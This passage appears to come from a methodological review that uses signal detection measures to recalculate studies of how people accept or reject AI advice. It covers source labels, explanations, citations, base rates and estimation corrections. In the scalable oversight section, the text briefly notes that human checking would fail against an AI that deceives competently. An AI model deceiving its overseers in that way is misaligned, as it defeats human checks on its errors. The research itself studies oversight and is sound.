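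The warning had just as little effect under acceptance coding. The group told to be sceptical agreed with 85.1% of correct advice and 44.2% of incorrect advice, compared with 85.9% and 46.0% in the other group. These rates give a d' of 1.19 with the warning and 1.17 without it, and a c of −0.45 and −0.49. If the warning did anything, it made people very slightly less willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong. It came only once, before the task, and Peters and Scharlau suggest that a disclaimer that stays on screen might work better.

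For the first three blocks of trials, each piece of advice had a 90% chance of being correct. The chance fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks, then returned to 90%. The average d' for classifying images was 2.0 before the drop, 1.3 to 1.4 during those three blocks and 2.0 afterwards.

Worse advice would lower this d' even if people judged it exactly as before, so a drop like that doesn't by itself show that they got worse at judging advice. With H fixed at 0.855 and F at 0.452, the formula for case coding gives a d' of 1.86 when 90% of the advice is correct and 1.24 when 60% is. This difference of 0.62 is about the size of the drop in the experiment. Acceptance rates for each phase would show whether people also handled the advice differently.

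Participants noticed the bad phase. Their trust ratings fell and their distrust ratings rose, and neither recovered once the advice improved. Yet their performance with the advice returned to its earlier level, as did their reported use of it. Thinking less of an AI therefore doesn't always make people agree with it less often.

### Recalculating the face experiment

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Half the faces were real. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI or from other people, and half the predictions were deliberately wrong. Pearson and colleagues report an average d' of 0.90, which they interpret as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones, and an average c of −0.28, which they interpret as a tendency to answer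 "real".

Their definitions of the four outcomes imply acceptance coding instead. A hit is a correct classification of a face when the guidance is correct, and a false alarm is an incorrect classification when the guidance is incorrect. Because there are only two possible answers, the person has followed the guidance in both cases.

On average, participants' answers matched the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was correct and on 17.3 of the 40 where it was incorrect. Recalculating from these reported averages gives H = 0.758 and F = 0.433, so d' = 0.87 and c = −0.26. Small differences from the published values are expected, because calculating d' from average rates is not the same as averaging each person's d'. The close match suggests that the published figures describe how well people told correct guidance from incorrect, and how far they leaned towards following it.

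The difference matters most for c. A participant who answers "real" to every face would match the guidance on half of the 40 faces with correct guidance, because 20 of them are real, so H = 0.50. Of the 40 faces with incorrect guidance, the guidance labels the 20 synthetic ones "real", so F = 0.50 too. On this coding c is 0, which indicates no bias, even though the participant always answers "real". A participant who follows every prediction would say "real" half the time but have an extremely negative c. To measure a lean towards "real", a researcher would have to count "real" responses separately for real and synthetic faces.

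The mistake matters less for d' in this design. Because half the guidance was wrong, the averages imply that people classified 66% of faces correctly, as the paper also reports. If they had no bias towards answering "real" or "synthetic", their d' for telling the faces apart would be about 0.84, close to 0.87. The two values would have differed more if most of the guidance had been correct.

The comparison with people who had no guidance doesn't support another of Pearson and colleagues' conclusions, that people used the guidance strategically by following it more when it was right. In an earlier study, people without guidance classified such faces with 67% accuracy. If they had received this guidance and ignored it, their answers would have matched it on about 26.8 of the 40 faces where it was correct and 13.2 of the 40 where it was wrong, giving a d' of 0.88 and a c of 0. The guided participants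 had almost the same d' and a lower c. Guidance seems to have made people more willing to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, while they remained only as good at telling correct guidance from incorrect as their own skill with faces allowed. Because the comparison uses different groups of people, it can't rule out a small improvement in d'.

Participants also said how much they had used the guidance. The same recalculation works for each group.

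| Said they used the guidance | Followed correct guidance (of 40) | Followed incorrect guidance (of 40) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 29.6 | 20.1 | 0.64 | −0.32 |
| Sometimes | 30.8 | 17.1 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Never | 29.6 | 14.0 | 1.03 | −0.13 |

Pearson and colleagues found a higher c among people who said they never used the guidance than among those who said they always did, and interpreted the difference as a weaker tendency to call faces real. If c instead measures the tendency to follow the guidance, the difference is expected. But the "never" group's c is still below zero, which would mean that they too tended to follow it. They got 29.6 faces right when the guidance was correct and 26.0 when it was wrong, although the study rotated the faces so that each appeared with both kinds of guidance. The guidance apparently influenced even people who said they had not used it.

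The recalculation also better explains why people who said they trusted others more had a slightly lower c. On the recalculated meaning of c, they were a little more willing to follow the guidance. Pearson and colleagues instead suggest that trusting people may assume by default that a face is real.

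## Experiments where acceptance and discrimination came apart

Researchers can test whether people become readier to accept answers without getting better at judging them by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the name of their source. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026) asked 103 people to judge 30 answers each as correct or incorrect. Half the answers were labelled "ChatGPT" and half "Computer", but the researchers had prepared all of them. Which set of problems went with which label varied at random between participants.

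Twenty of the problems were puzzles in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together, and the bat costs €1.00 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs €0.10, but it costs €0.05. Ten puzzles came with the right answer and ten with the tempting wrong one. The other ten problems were simple sums, such as 3 apples plus 4 apples, and all came with the right answer.

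| | "ChatGPT" | "Computer" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers to puzzles (H) | 51.1% | 47.4% |
| Accepted wrong answers to puzzles (F) | 54.2% | 50.3% |
| Accepted right answers to simple sums | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| Accepted answers of all kinds | 68.0% | 63.4% |
| Mean d', puzzles only | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Mean c, puzzles only | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Overall acceptance was 4.6 percentage points higher under the ChatGPT label, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 1.8 to 7.4 points. Discrimination on the puzzles hardly differed, with a difference in d' of −0.007 and an interval from −0.176 to 0.161. Near chance, a d' difference of 0.17 corresponds to about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, so the label can't have made much difference to how well the average participant judged these puzzles.

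The puzzle results don't establish that the label changed bias either. The shift in c was −0.084, toward readier acceptance, but its interval runs from −0.178 to 0.011, which includes zero.

The rise was clearest on the simple sums, where the ChatGPT label multiplied the odds of acceptance by about six. All the sums were correct, so they have no false alarm rate. Without wrong sums, such as 3 apples plus 4 apples makes 8, we can't tell whether people became readier to accept any sum or better at checking them. A few participants also strongly influenced the result. The published rates imply that nine people who each rejected at least two of the ten correct sums made more than half of all the rejections under the "Computer" label. Without those nine, overall acceptance was still 3.9 points higher under the ChatGPT label.

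Percent correct over all 30 judgements was 65.2% under the "ChatGPT" label and 63.2% under the "Computer" label. Two thirds of the answers were right, so accepting answers more readily tends to raise this score. On the puzzles alone, percent correct was about 48.5% under both labels.

Mean d' was near zero probably because some participants could tell the right answers from the tempting wrong ones, while others consistently preferred the tempting ones, and the two groups cancelled out in the average. Each person's d' is very noisy, since it is based on only five right and five wrong answers per label, but pure guessing would give a standard deviation across participants of only about 0.76. The observed standard deviations were 0.99 and 1.13.

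### Explanations

Unlike a label, an explanation gives people something to check, so it could improve discrimination as well as raise acceptance. The experiment by Palod and colleagues on hard exam problems had one group that saw only an argument that the answer was right and another that saw a summary of the model's reasoning. The other groups saw the answer alone, the reasoning trace or arguments on both sides. The d' and c values below are calculated from each group's published acceptance rates.

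| What participants saw | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rates they report don't support such a sharp contrast. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw the answer alone, and accepted wrong answers equally often. They also had the highest d' of the five groups. The result for one-sided arguments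 fits the conclusion better, because acceptance was higher for both right and wrong answers. Even so, the increase was much larger for right answers (14 points against 4).

The reasoning trace and the two-sided arguments differ mainly in c, so the two groups are at different points on almost the same ROC curve. The two-sided arguments had the lowest F, which is still a reason to prefer them if accepted errors are the main concern.

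None of these differences in d' is reliable. The explanation groups' d' values exceed the answer-only group's by 0.23 to 0.42, but the 95% interval around each difference extends about 0.5 either way, even if we treat every judgement as independent. Combining all four explanation groups gives an advantage of about 0.3, with an interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.7. Explanations may well have helped people discriminate in this experiment, but the groups were too small to tell.

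Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. H and F can be calculated from the published percentages for the reasoning trace. When people called the trace helpful, they accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones (d' = 0.21). When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 53% and 22% (d' = 0.83). People therefore accepted more answers when they found the trace helpful, but were worse at telling right from wrong. But they gave this rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

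A much larger body of data also gives little reason to expect explanations to help in general. Berger and colleagues examined over 50,000 decisions by 1,423 people in 16 experimental conditions where an AI explained its advice. They had thought explanations might raise d' and make people more willing to take advice, but found no clear pattern in either measure across the datasets.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

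In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that cites medical sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw the AI's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Here, H covers only switches from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, and F covers only switches from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. The d' and c values are again calculated from the published counts.

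| Physician's view of the citations | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0.35 | −0.56 |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The difference in c is about 1.5, far more than chance would produce. The estimated difference in d' is also large, but the rates for wrong advice come from fewer than 50 cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from about −1.6 to 0.3. We therefore can't conclude that apparent support made the physicians worse at telling good advice from bad.

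The difference in c doesn't necessarily mean that citations made physicians less careful. Support wasn't assigned at random. Physicians judged it themselves, and someone already inclined to accept an answer may read its sources generously. Citations are also evidence that an answer is correct. On questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Sorting cases by perceived support therefore also sorts them by how much evidence the physician had, which can lower c even if the physician's standard never changed.

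Under either interpretation, the practical danger is that physicians will abandon correct answers. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer.

### Interfaces with and without a recommendation

In the word-theme experiment by Benk and Miller, the signal was the theme, so c measured how readily participants said "present". One of the four kinds of AI help gave no recommendation. Participants used it to explore the evidence and the uncertainty around it, then decided for themselves. The other three gave a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations.

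Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. Of the three interfaces with a recommendation, the one that showed nothing else lowered c least (by 0.19) and the one with an explanation lowered it most (by 0.34). With the interface that gave no recommendation, c was 0.09 lower than for people working alone, which was not a significant difference. Decisions with that interface took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 seconds when people saw just the recommendation.

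Benk and Miller call the change in threshold a "hidden bias" that recommendations introduce. But people working alone were already strongly biased towards saying "absent", and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral by lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82. For someone with a d' of 1, this would raise the hit rate from 25% to 37% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 9%. In a forensic search, where a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person, the extra false alarms might outweigh the extra hits. But on a balanced set, the change would raise percent correct from 60% to 64%.

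The results don't establish that the interface without a recommendation shifts people's thresholds less than the bare recommendation does. Only the bare recommendation had a significant effect on c, but the 95% interval for the other interface's effect runs from about −0.21 to 0.03, which includes the bare recommendation's effect.

### Overseers who know the AI is usually right

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to let people check AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report two scalable oversight experiments led by the research group Modulo Research. They examined cases where the AI was right separately from cases where it was wrong. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

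In the first experiment, 192 people answered four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered once alone, then again after questioning a language model. The model's initial answer, which the researchers had recorded beforehand, was right on three of the four questions. The participants' final accuracy was 71%, below the model's 75%.

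Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. Together with the overall accuracy, this gives H = 0.82 and F = 0.63, so d' is about 0.60 and c about −0.62. Participants' own first answers were 55% correct. If they were equally accurate whether the model was right or wrong, relying on those answers alone would give a d' of 0.25 and a c of 0. Questioning the model seems to have made participants more willing to agree with it and somewhat better at telling when it was wrong.

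Some of the apparent gain came from the model changing its answer. In 20 of the 72 cases, it gave arguments for the right answer during the conversation, so the participant did not have to overrule it. In another 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the right answer by combining its replies to different questions. Recchia and colleagues note that catching contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

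Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They were more accurate than the others when the model's initial answer was wrong, and the researchers saw no matching loss when it was right. This is the experiment's clearest hint of better discrimination, but the comparison was exploratory. The researchers had planned in advance to test whether two-sided arguments would widen the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones, and they found no significant effect. The arguments clearly made people move less towards the model's answer overall, which on its own is a change in bias.

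The second experiment gave 106 freelancers much more time, about 20 minutes of online research for each of the 48 questions they answered. They first read GPT-4's answer to each question, and these answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, not a significant difference.

When the AI is right 75% of the time, an accuracy of 74% can reflect very different levels of discrimination. Someone with H = 0.95 and F = 0.89 would score 74% with a d' of 0.42, while someone with H = 0.80 and F = 0.44 would get the same score with a d' of 0.99. The changes in confidence are better evidence that people discriminated to some extent, because they moved towards the AI's answer more strongly when it was right than when it was wrong. But their own research also made them more confident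 in its wrong answers. The suggestions, if anything, made discrimination worse, because people who received them moved less towards right answers and just as far towards wrong ones.

### A polite chatbot

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2024), in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, did report better discrimination in an experiment on a chatbot's tone. They gave 196 students a difficult quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions. Some students worked alone, and the rest had help from a simulated chatbot that was either polite or neutral in tone. The chatbot got nine questions wrong, and each wrong answer matched one of the quiz options. Students with the polite chatbot were modestly more sensitive to its errors and less ready to rely on it.

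The tone itself may not have been the cause. Pak and colleagues made the polite versions by asking a chatbot to rephrase the neutral ones, which also made the answers about 8 to 10 words longer on average. In the example they print, a false account of who designed Hearst Castle, the rephrasing also added a hint of doubt. The polite version ends by saying that the architect's role "warrants polite further inquiry", and the neutral version has nothing similar. If other false answers contained similar phrases, the polite chatbot's errors were easier to spot.

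### How much a null result for d' can support

A study that finds a change in c but none in d' supports the conclusion that the intervention affected only bias if it measured d' precisely enough. Near H = F = 0.5, the sampling variance of z for a rate from n judgements is about 1.57/n. Comparing d' between two groups involves four such rates, so the 95% interval for the difference is about ±4.9/√n. The interval for the difference in c is half as wide because the formula for c halves the sum of the z-scores.

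| Judgements of each kind (correct and incorrect outputs), per group | Interval for a difference in d' | Interval for a difference in c |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.49 | ±0.25 |
| 400 | ±0.25 | ±0.12 |
| 2,500 | ±0.10 | ±0.05 |

The experiment by Palod and colleagues was roughly the size shown in the top row. A study of that size would often fail to detect an improvement from 50% to 59% in the best possible score on a balanced set due to an explanation. With eight answers per person, the bottom row would require 625 people in each group. These figures also assume that judgements are independent and that everyone discriminates equally well. Real differences between people usually widen the intervals when each condition has different participants.

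Benk and Miller had about 58 people per condition and 20 trials per person. Even with half the trials containing the theme and rates near 50%, the interval for a difference in d' between two conditions would extend about 0.2 either way, and it would be wider with rates as low as theirs. Their result is consistent with an unchanged d', but also with modest gains or losses.

Fabio and colleagues' interval is the narrowest, partly because every participant judged answers under both labels. But average discrimination on their puzzles was already zero, so even if the ChatGPT label makes people check answers less carefully, it could hardly reduce discrimination there. Testing whether the label has this effect would require problems on which people can tell right answers from wrong ones when there is no label.

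## How often the AI is right, and what mistakes cost

A negative c, which indicates a tendency to accept answers, isn't necessarily a fault. If an AI is nearly always right, an answer that looks slightly suspicious is still probably correct, so rejecting it will usually be a mistake. The best criterion depends on how often the AI is right (the base rate) and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### The best criterion

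Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, and let r be the cost of accepting an incorrect output divided by the cost of rejecting a correct one. A reviewer sees an output with evidence x. Accepting it has an expected cost of r × P(incorrect | x), and rejecting it has an expected cost of P(correct | x). Accepting is therefore better when

P(correct | x) / P(incorrect | x) > r

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the odds before seeing the evidence, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the same ratio of curve heights as β, taken at x instead of at the threshold. Rearranging gives the rule:

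Accept when the likelihood ratio > β* = r × (1 − p)/p

Landy derives the same rule from the values of all four outcomes. The cost of accepting an error is then the value of a correct rejection minus the value of a false alarm, and the cost of rejecting a correct output is the value of a hit minus the value of a miss. In the equal-variance model ln β = c·d', so the best criterion is

c* = ln β* / d' = [ln r + ln((1 − p)/p)] / d'

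The costs and the base rate add up on the log scale, so one can cancel the other. Because their sum is divided by d', people who discriminate poorly should rely more on the base rate. With an AI that is right 90% of the time and equal costs, the best c is −0.73 for someone with a d' of 3 and −4.39 for someone with a d' of 0.5, who should in effect accept everything.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses the same rule, with errors as the signal, to define over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes". By this definition, a high false alarm rate isn't evidence of over-reliance unless we also know the stakes.

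### A reviewer with a d' of 1.5

| AI is right | Cost of accepting an error (r) | Best c | H | F | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.773 | 0.227 | 77.3% |
| 50% | 9 | 1.46 | 0.237 | 0.013 | 61.2% |
| 90% | 1 | −1.46 | 0.987 | 0.763 | 91.2% |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | 0.773 | 0.227 | 77.3% |
| 99% | 1 | −3.06 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 99.0% |
| 99% | 9 | −1.60 | 0.991 | 0.802 | 98.3% |

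When the AI is right 90% of the time and accepting an incorrect output is as bad as rejecting a correct one, this reviewer can judge at most 91.2% of outputs correctly, 1.2 points more than by accepting everything. Even then, the reviewer still accepts three quarters of the incorrect outputs. A stricter reviewer would catch more of them, but would reject so many correct outputs that they would make more mistakes overall.

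If accepting an error is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct output, this exactly offsets the 9-to-1 odds that an output is correct, and the best c is 0. Moving the criterion from −1.46 to 0 lowers percent correct to 77.3%, but it also reduces the total loss from about 700 to about 410 units per 1,000 outputs, counting each rejected correct output as one unit. Accepting everything gives a loss of 900 units.

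When the AI is right 99% of the time and accepting an error is as bad as rejecting a correct output, the reviewer's judgement is almost worthless. The best criterion catches about one error in 100 and results in one fewer mistake per roughly 28,000 outputs than accepting everything. Even if accepting an error is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct output, the best criterion lets 80% of errors through. A neutral criterion would be best only if accepting an error were 99 times as bad.

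The rule can also be used to work out how bad one kind of mistake would have to be, relative to the other, to justify a person's hit and false alarm rates. The checking reviewer from earlier, with H = 0.85 and F = 0.30, has a β of about 0.67. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, that criterion is best if accepting an error is about six times as bad as rejecting a correct output.

In the question-answering experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the model was right on three questions in four, and participants accepted 63% of its wrong answers. If all mistakes are equally bad, participants should have accepted more answers, even though the 63% may look like over-reliance. Their c was −0.62, and the best value was far lower, at −1.83. With the same discrimination, they could have scored just over 75% instead of 71% by accepting more.

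These calculations leave out the effort of checking. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as an AI becomes more reliable, organisations will find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. The effort of checking each output stays the same while the chance of finding an error shrinks.

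### When the person and the AI disagree

The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled show how far people's criteria are from the best ones when they disagree with the AI. In six, each person answered both with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could count how often people switched. In the other four, different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers inferred switching by comparing the two groups' answers to each case. They counted acceptance as zero for any case where everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI. If such cases were more common when the AI was right, this would lower H more than F and make people look less discriminating and more reluctant to accept advice than they were.

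The paper plots d' and c for each dataset but doesn't list the values. The pooled rates, H = 0.34 and F = 0.20, give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad, and they were reluctant to take either.

Whether such reluctance is a mistake depends on how accurate the person and the AI are. If their errors are independent, as Berger and colleagues assume for simplicity, the AI is right and the person wrong with probability p(1 − q), where q is the person's own accuracy. The reverse happens with probability q(1 − p). With equal costs, the best β for disagreements is therefore

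β* = [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

Here β* is the person's odds of being right divided by the AI's. When the two are equally accurate, β* is 1 and the best c is 0. The best c is negative when the AI is more accurate and positive when the person is. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so the AI should be right in about 87% of disagreements. In classifying book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so the AI should be right in only about 42% of disagreements, and some reluctance to accept its answers makes sense.

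In the pooled data, people ended up with the right answer in about 52% of disagreements. Always switching to the AI's answer would have raised this to 62%, and using the best criterion for a d' of 0.43, about −1.12, would have raised it to 63%.

People also don't seem to adjust their criterion to their own ability. Berger and colleagues found no systematic differences in d' or c between people who did well without advice and people who did badly, although those who did badly should take more advice.

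Berger and colleagues propose that when a person and the AI disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer should break the tie. In all ten datasets this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. They attribute the advantage mainly to people's difficulty in telling good advice from bad, and also to their reluctance to take advice. The pooled rates suggest that reluctance matters more. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. Their d' was therefore 0.48, only slightly above the 0.43 of people who received advice, but their c was −0.31 instead of 0.63. On these averages, tiebreakers did no better on disagreements than always following the AI would have done. Results differed widely between tasks, however. For the book reviews, the c of people with advice was already close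 to neutral, so they could have matched the tiebreakers only by discriminating much better.

### What people do when targets are rare

People change their criteria with the base rate. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, where someone looks for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour in a scan. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards.

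Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where 1% to 30% of displays contained a target with one where 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, people were much readier to say "absent", with the criterion shifting by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). d' did not change reliably; the difference was 0.13 standard deviations (interval −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller than 1.80.

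If the rare target is an AI error, saying "absent" means accepting the output, so the shift corresponds to a lower c in acceptance coding. This is the direction in which c should move under the optimal rule, but the shift may even be too small to maximise percent correct. Someone who misses 7% of targets on a balanced set with no bias has a d' of about 2.95. To make the fewest mistakes overall, that person should miss about 23% of targets at a prevalence of 10% and 53% at 1%, well above the 16% and 30% in Wolfe's experiment. Similarly, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the higher reliability warrants. In security or cancer screening, though, a miss is far worse than a false alarm, so even a partial shift towards saying "absent" can be harmful.

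Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, the shift reverses, and people call more things targets as real targets become rare. People who use chatbots at work seldom get quick feedback on every answer, so laboratory studies with feedback may overstate how much rare errors would change their criterion.

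Kunar's own experiments tested whether the timing of a computer's prompts affects the criterion. Students searched 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. Because prevalence stayed at 10%, the experiments can't show how rarity affects the criterion. A red box correctly marked 60 of the cancers and also appeared on a quarter of the images without cancer. In one condition the box appeared with the image. In the other, students judged the image alone, then saw it again with any box and could change their answer. They missed 29% of cancers in the first condition and 21% in the second, with no significant difference in false alarms. Overall, d' did not differ between the conditions, but c moved towards saying "cancer" when the box came later.

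Kunar calls these results puzzling, because a change in criterion alone should have raised false alarms too. Correct boxes also raised d' compared with incorrect boxes or no boxes, but this d' comes from case coding, so it doesn't show that people could tell correct boxes from incorrect ones.

### Tests with rarer AI errors

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested an aid that was right on either 65% or 90% of trials. For each of 120 missions, 193 people used the aid's advice to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, then received feedback. Half of them saw a more detailed display of how the aid had calculated its scores.

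The hit rate was 0.88 with the less reliable aid and 0.93 with the more reliable one. A response counted as a hit only if the participant also said correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Overall, the rate at which participants rejected wrong advice didn't differ significantly between the two aids. With the detailed display, however, it fell from 76% with the less reliable aid to 65% with the more reliable one, so the false alarm rate (F) rose from 0.24 to 0.35.

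Gegoff and colleagues don't report d' or c. With the detailed display, the hit rate averaged 0.94 and didn't differ significantly between the two aids. If it was 0.94 for both, d' was about 2.26 with the less reliable aid and 1.94 with the more reliable one, and c fell from −0.42 to −0.59. People also decided about three seconds faster with the more reliable aid. These results would fit less careful checking, which lowers discrimination and makes people more willing to accept recommendations. The evidence is weak because the more reliable aid gave each participant at most 12 wrong recommendations.

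People may also stop checking soon after an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign. They fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the task just before had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, and without knowing how often people wrongly challenged correct work, we can't tell whether d' or c changed.

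### From balanced experiments to everyday use

Many experiments show people equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, but the AI systems that people use are usually right far more often. Suppose reviewers in a balanced study have a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0, so they accept 23% of errors. They then review the outputs of an AI that is right 90% of the time. If they don't adapt to the new base rate, they will still accept 23% of errors, and nearly three quarters of the outputs they reject will be correct. If they do adapt and try to be right as often as possible, they will accept about 76% of errors.

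The difference can be large in breast cancer screening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms that other radiologists had already read in ordinary screening. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer, whereas cancer is rare in ordinary screening.

| Where radiologists read the mammograms | Flagged, cancer present | Flagged, no cancer | d' | c |
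|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 64% | 4% | 2.04 | 0.67 |
| Study with half cancers | 84% | 33% | 1.42 | −0.28 |

The d' and c values are calculated from the published counts, with "cancer" as the signal. The criterion differs by almost one unit on identical images. d' also differs, but the readers and the setting were different, so prevalence may not be the reason.

The base rate can also determine whether an intervention raises or lowers accuracy. Suppose a new interface lowers c from 0 to −0.3 and leaves d' at 1.5. Percent correct falls from 77% to 76% on a balanced set, but rises from 77% to 84% with an AI that is right 90% of the time. But if accepting an error costs nine times as much as rejecting a correct output, the interface raises the total cost with this AI by about 4%.

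A study that aims to predict how many errors people will accept should match the AI's error rate and the consequences of mistakes in practice, even though it will contain few errors and measure the false alarm rate imprecisely. A study with equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs estimates d' more efficiently, but it will overestimate d' in everyday use if people check less carefully when errors are rare.

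Adding reviewers won't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who work with a similar base rate can develop the same bias, so combining their judgements doesn't cancel out their mistakes. Changing what reviewers see may work better. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of trials with many targets and full feedback made people readier to report targets, even after targets became rare again. The equivalent for AI would be to give reviewers occasional batches containing many known errors and tell them which ones they missed.

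## Estimating d' from few judgements

When an AI makes few errors, a study of its real outputs must estimate F from only a few judgements. Even balanced experiments often show each participant only ten or twenty outputs. With so few judgements, an estimate of d' can be far off, and sometimes the formula gives no finite value.

A participant who judges ten correct and ten incorrect outputs, and accepts nine of the correct and three of the incorrect, has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.30. The z-scores of these rates are 1.282 and −0.524, so d' is 1.81.

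A second participant accepts all ten correct outputs and three incorrect ones, so H = 1. The normal curve never reaches zero, so some of it lies below any threshold. A hit rate of exactly 1 would therefore need a threshold infinitely far below the mean for correct outputs, which makes z(1), and so d', infinite. A false alarm rate of exactly 0 also makes d' infinite, because it would need a threshold infinitely far above the mean for incorrect outputs.

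Accepting ten out of ten correct outputs doesn't show that someone's true hit rate is 1, though. Someone with a true hit rate of 90% will accept all ten about 35% of the time. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, argues that people are unlikely to discriminate perfectly, so attributing such rates to chance and correcting them is reasonable.

### Two corrections

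The *log-linear correction* adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (correct outputs + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (incorrect outputs + 1)

Its advocates apply it to every participant, including those with no rates of 0 or 1. The *1/(2N) correction* changes only those extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of outputs used to calculate the rate. Stanislaw and Todorov call this the most common remedy.

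| Correct outputs accepted | Incorrect outputs accepted | d', uncorrected | d', log-linear | d', 1/(2N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1.81 | 1.57 | 1.81 |
| 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Infinite | 2.16 | 2.17 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Infinite | 3.38 | 3.29 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the bottom row depend on the set being balanced. The reviewer described at the start, who accepted all 900 correct outputs and all 100 incorrect ones, gets a d' of about 0.68 under either correction. Both corrections in effect add half a rejection to each group, which is a larger share of the 100 incorrect outputs than of the 900 correct ones. In an unbalanced study, participants who never reject anything will therefore appear to discriminate.

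Researchers can avoid corrections by adding up several people's counts before calculating the rates, but Stanislaw and Todorov advise this only for people with similar discrimination and bias. Suppose Reviewer A has H = 0.90 and F = 0.50, and Reviewer B, who is stricter, has H = 0.50 and F = 0.10. Each has a d' of 1.28. Together they accept 70% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones, which gives a d' of only 1.05.

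### The ceiling

A corrected d' can't exceed the value for a perfect score, which depends on how many outputs the participant judged.

| Outputs of each kind | Perfect score, log-linear | Perfect score, 1/(2N) | One miss, log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
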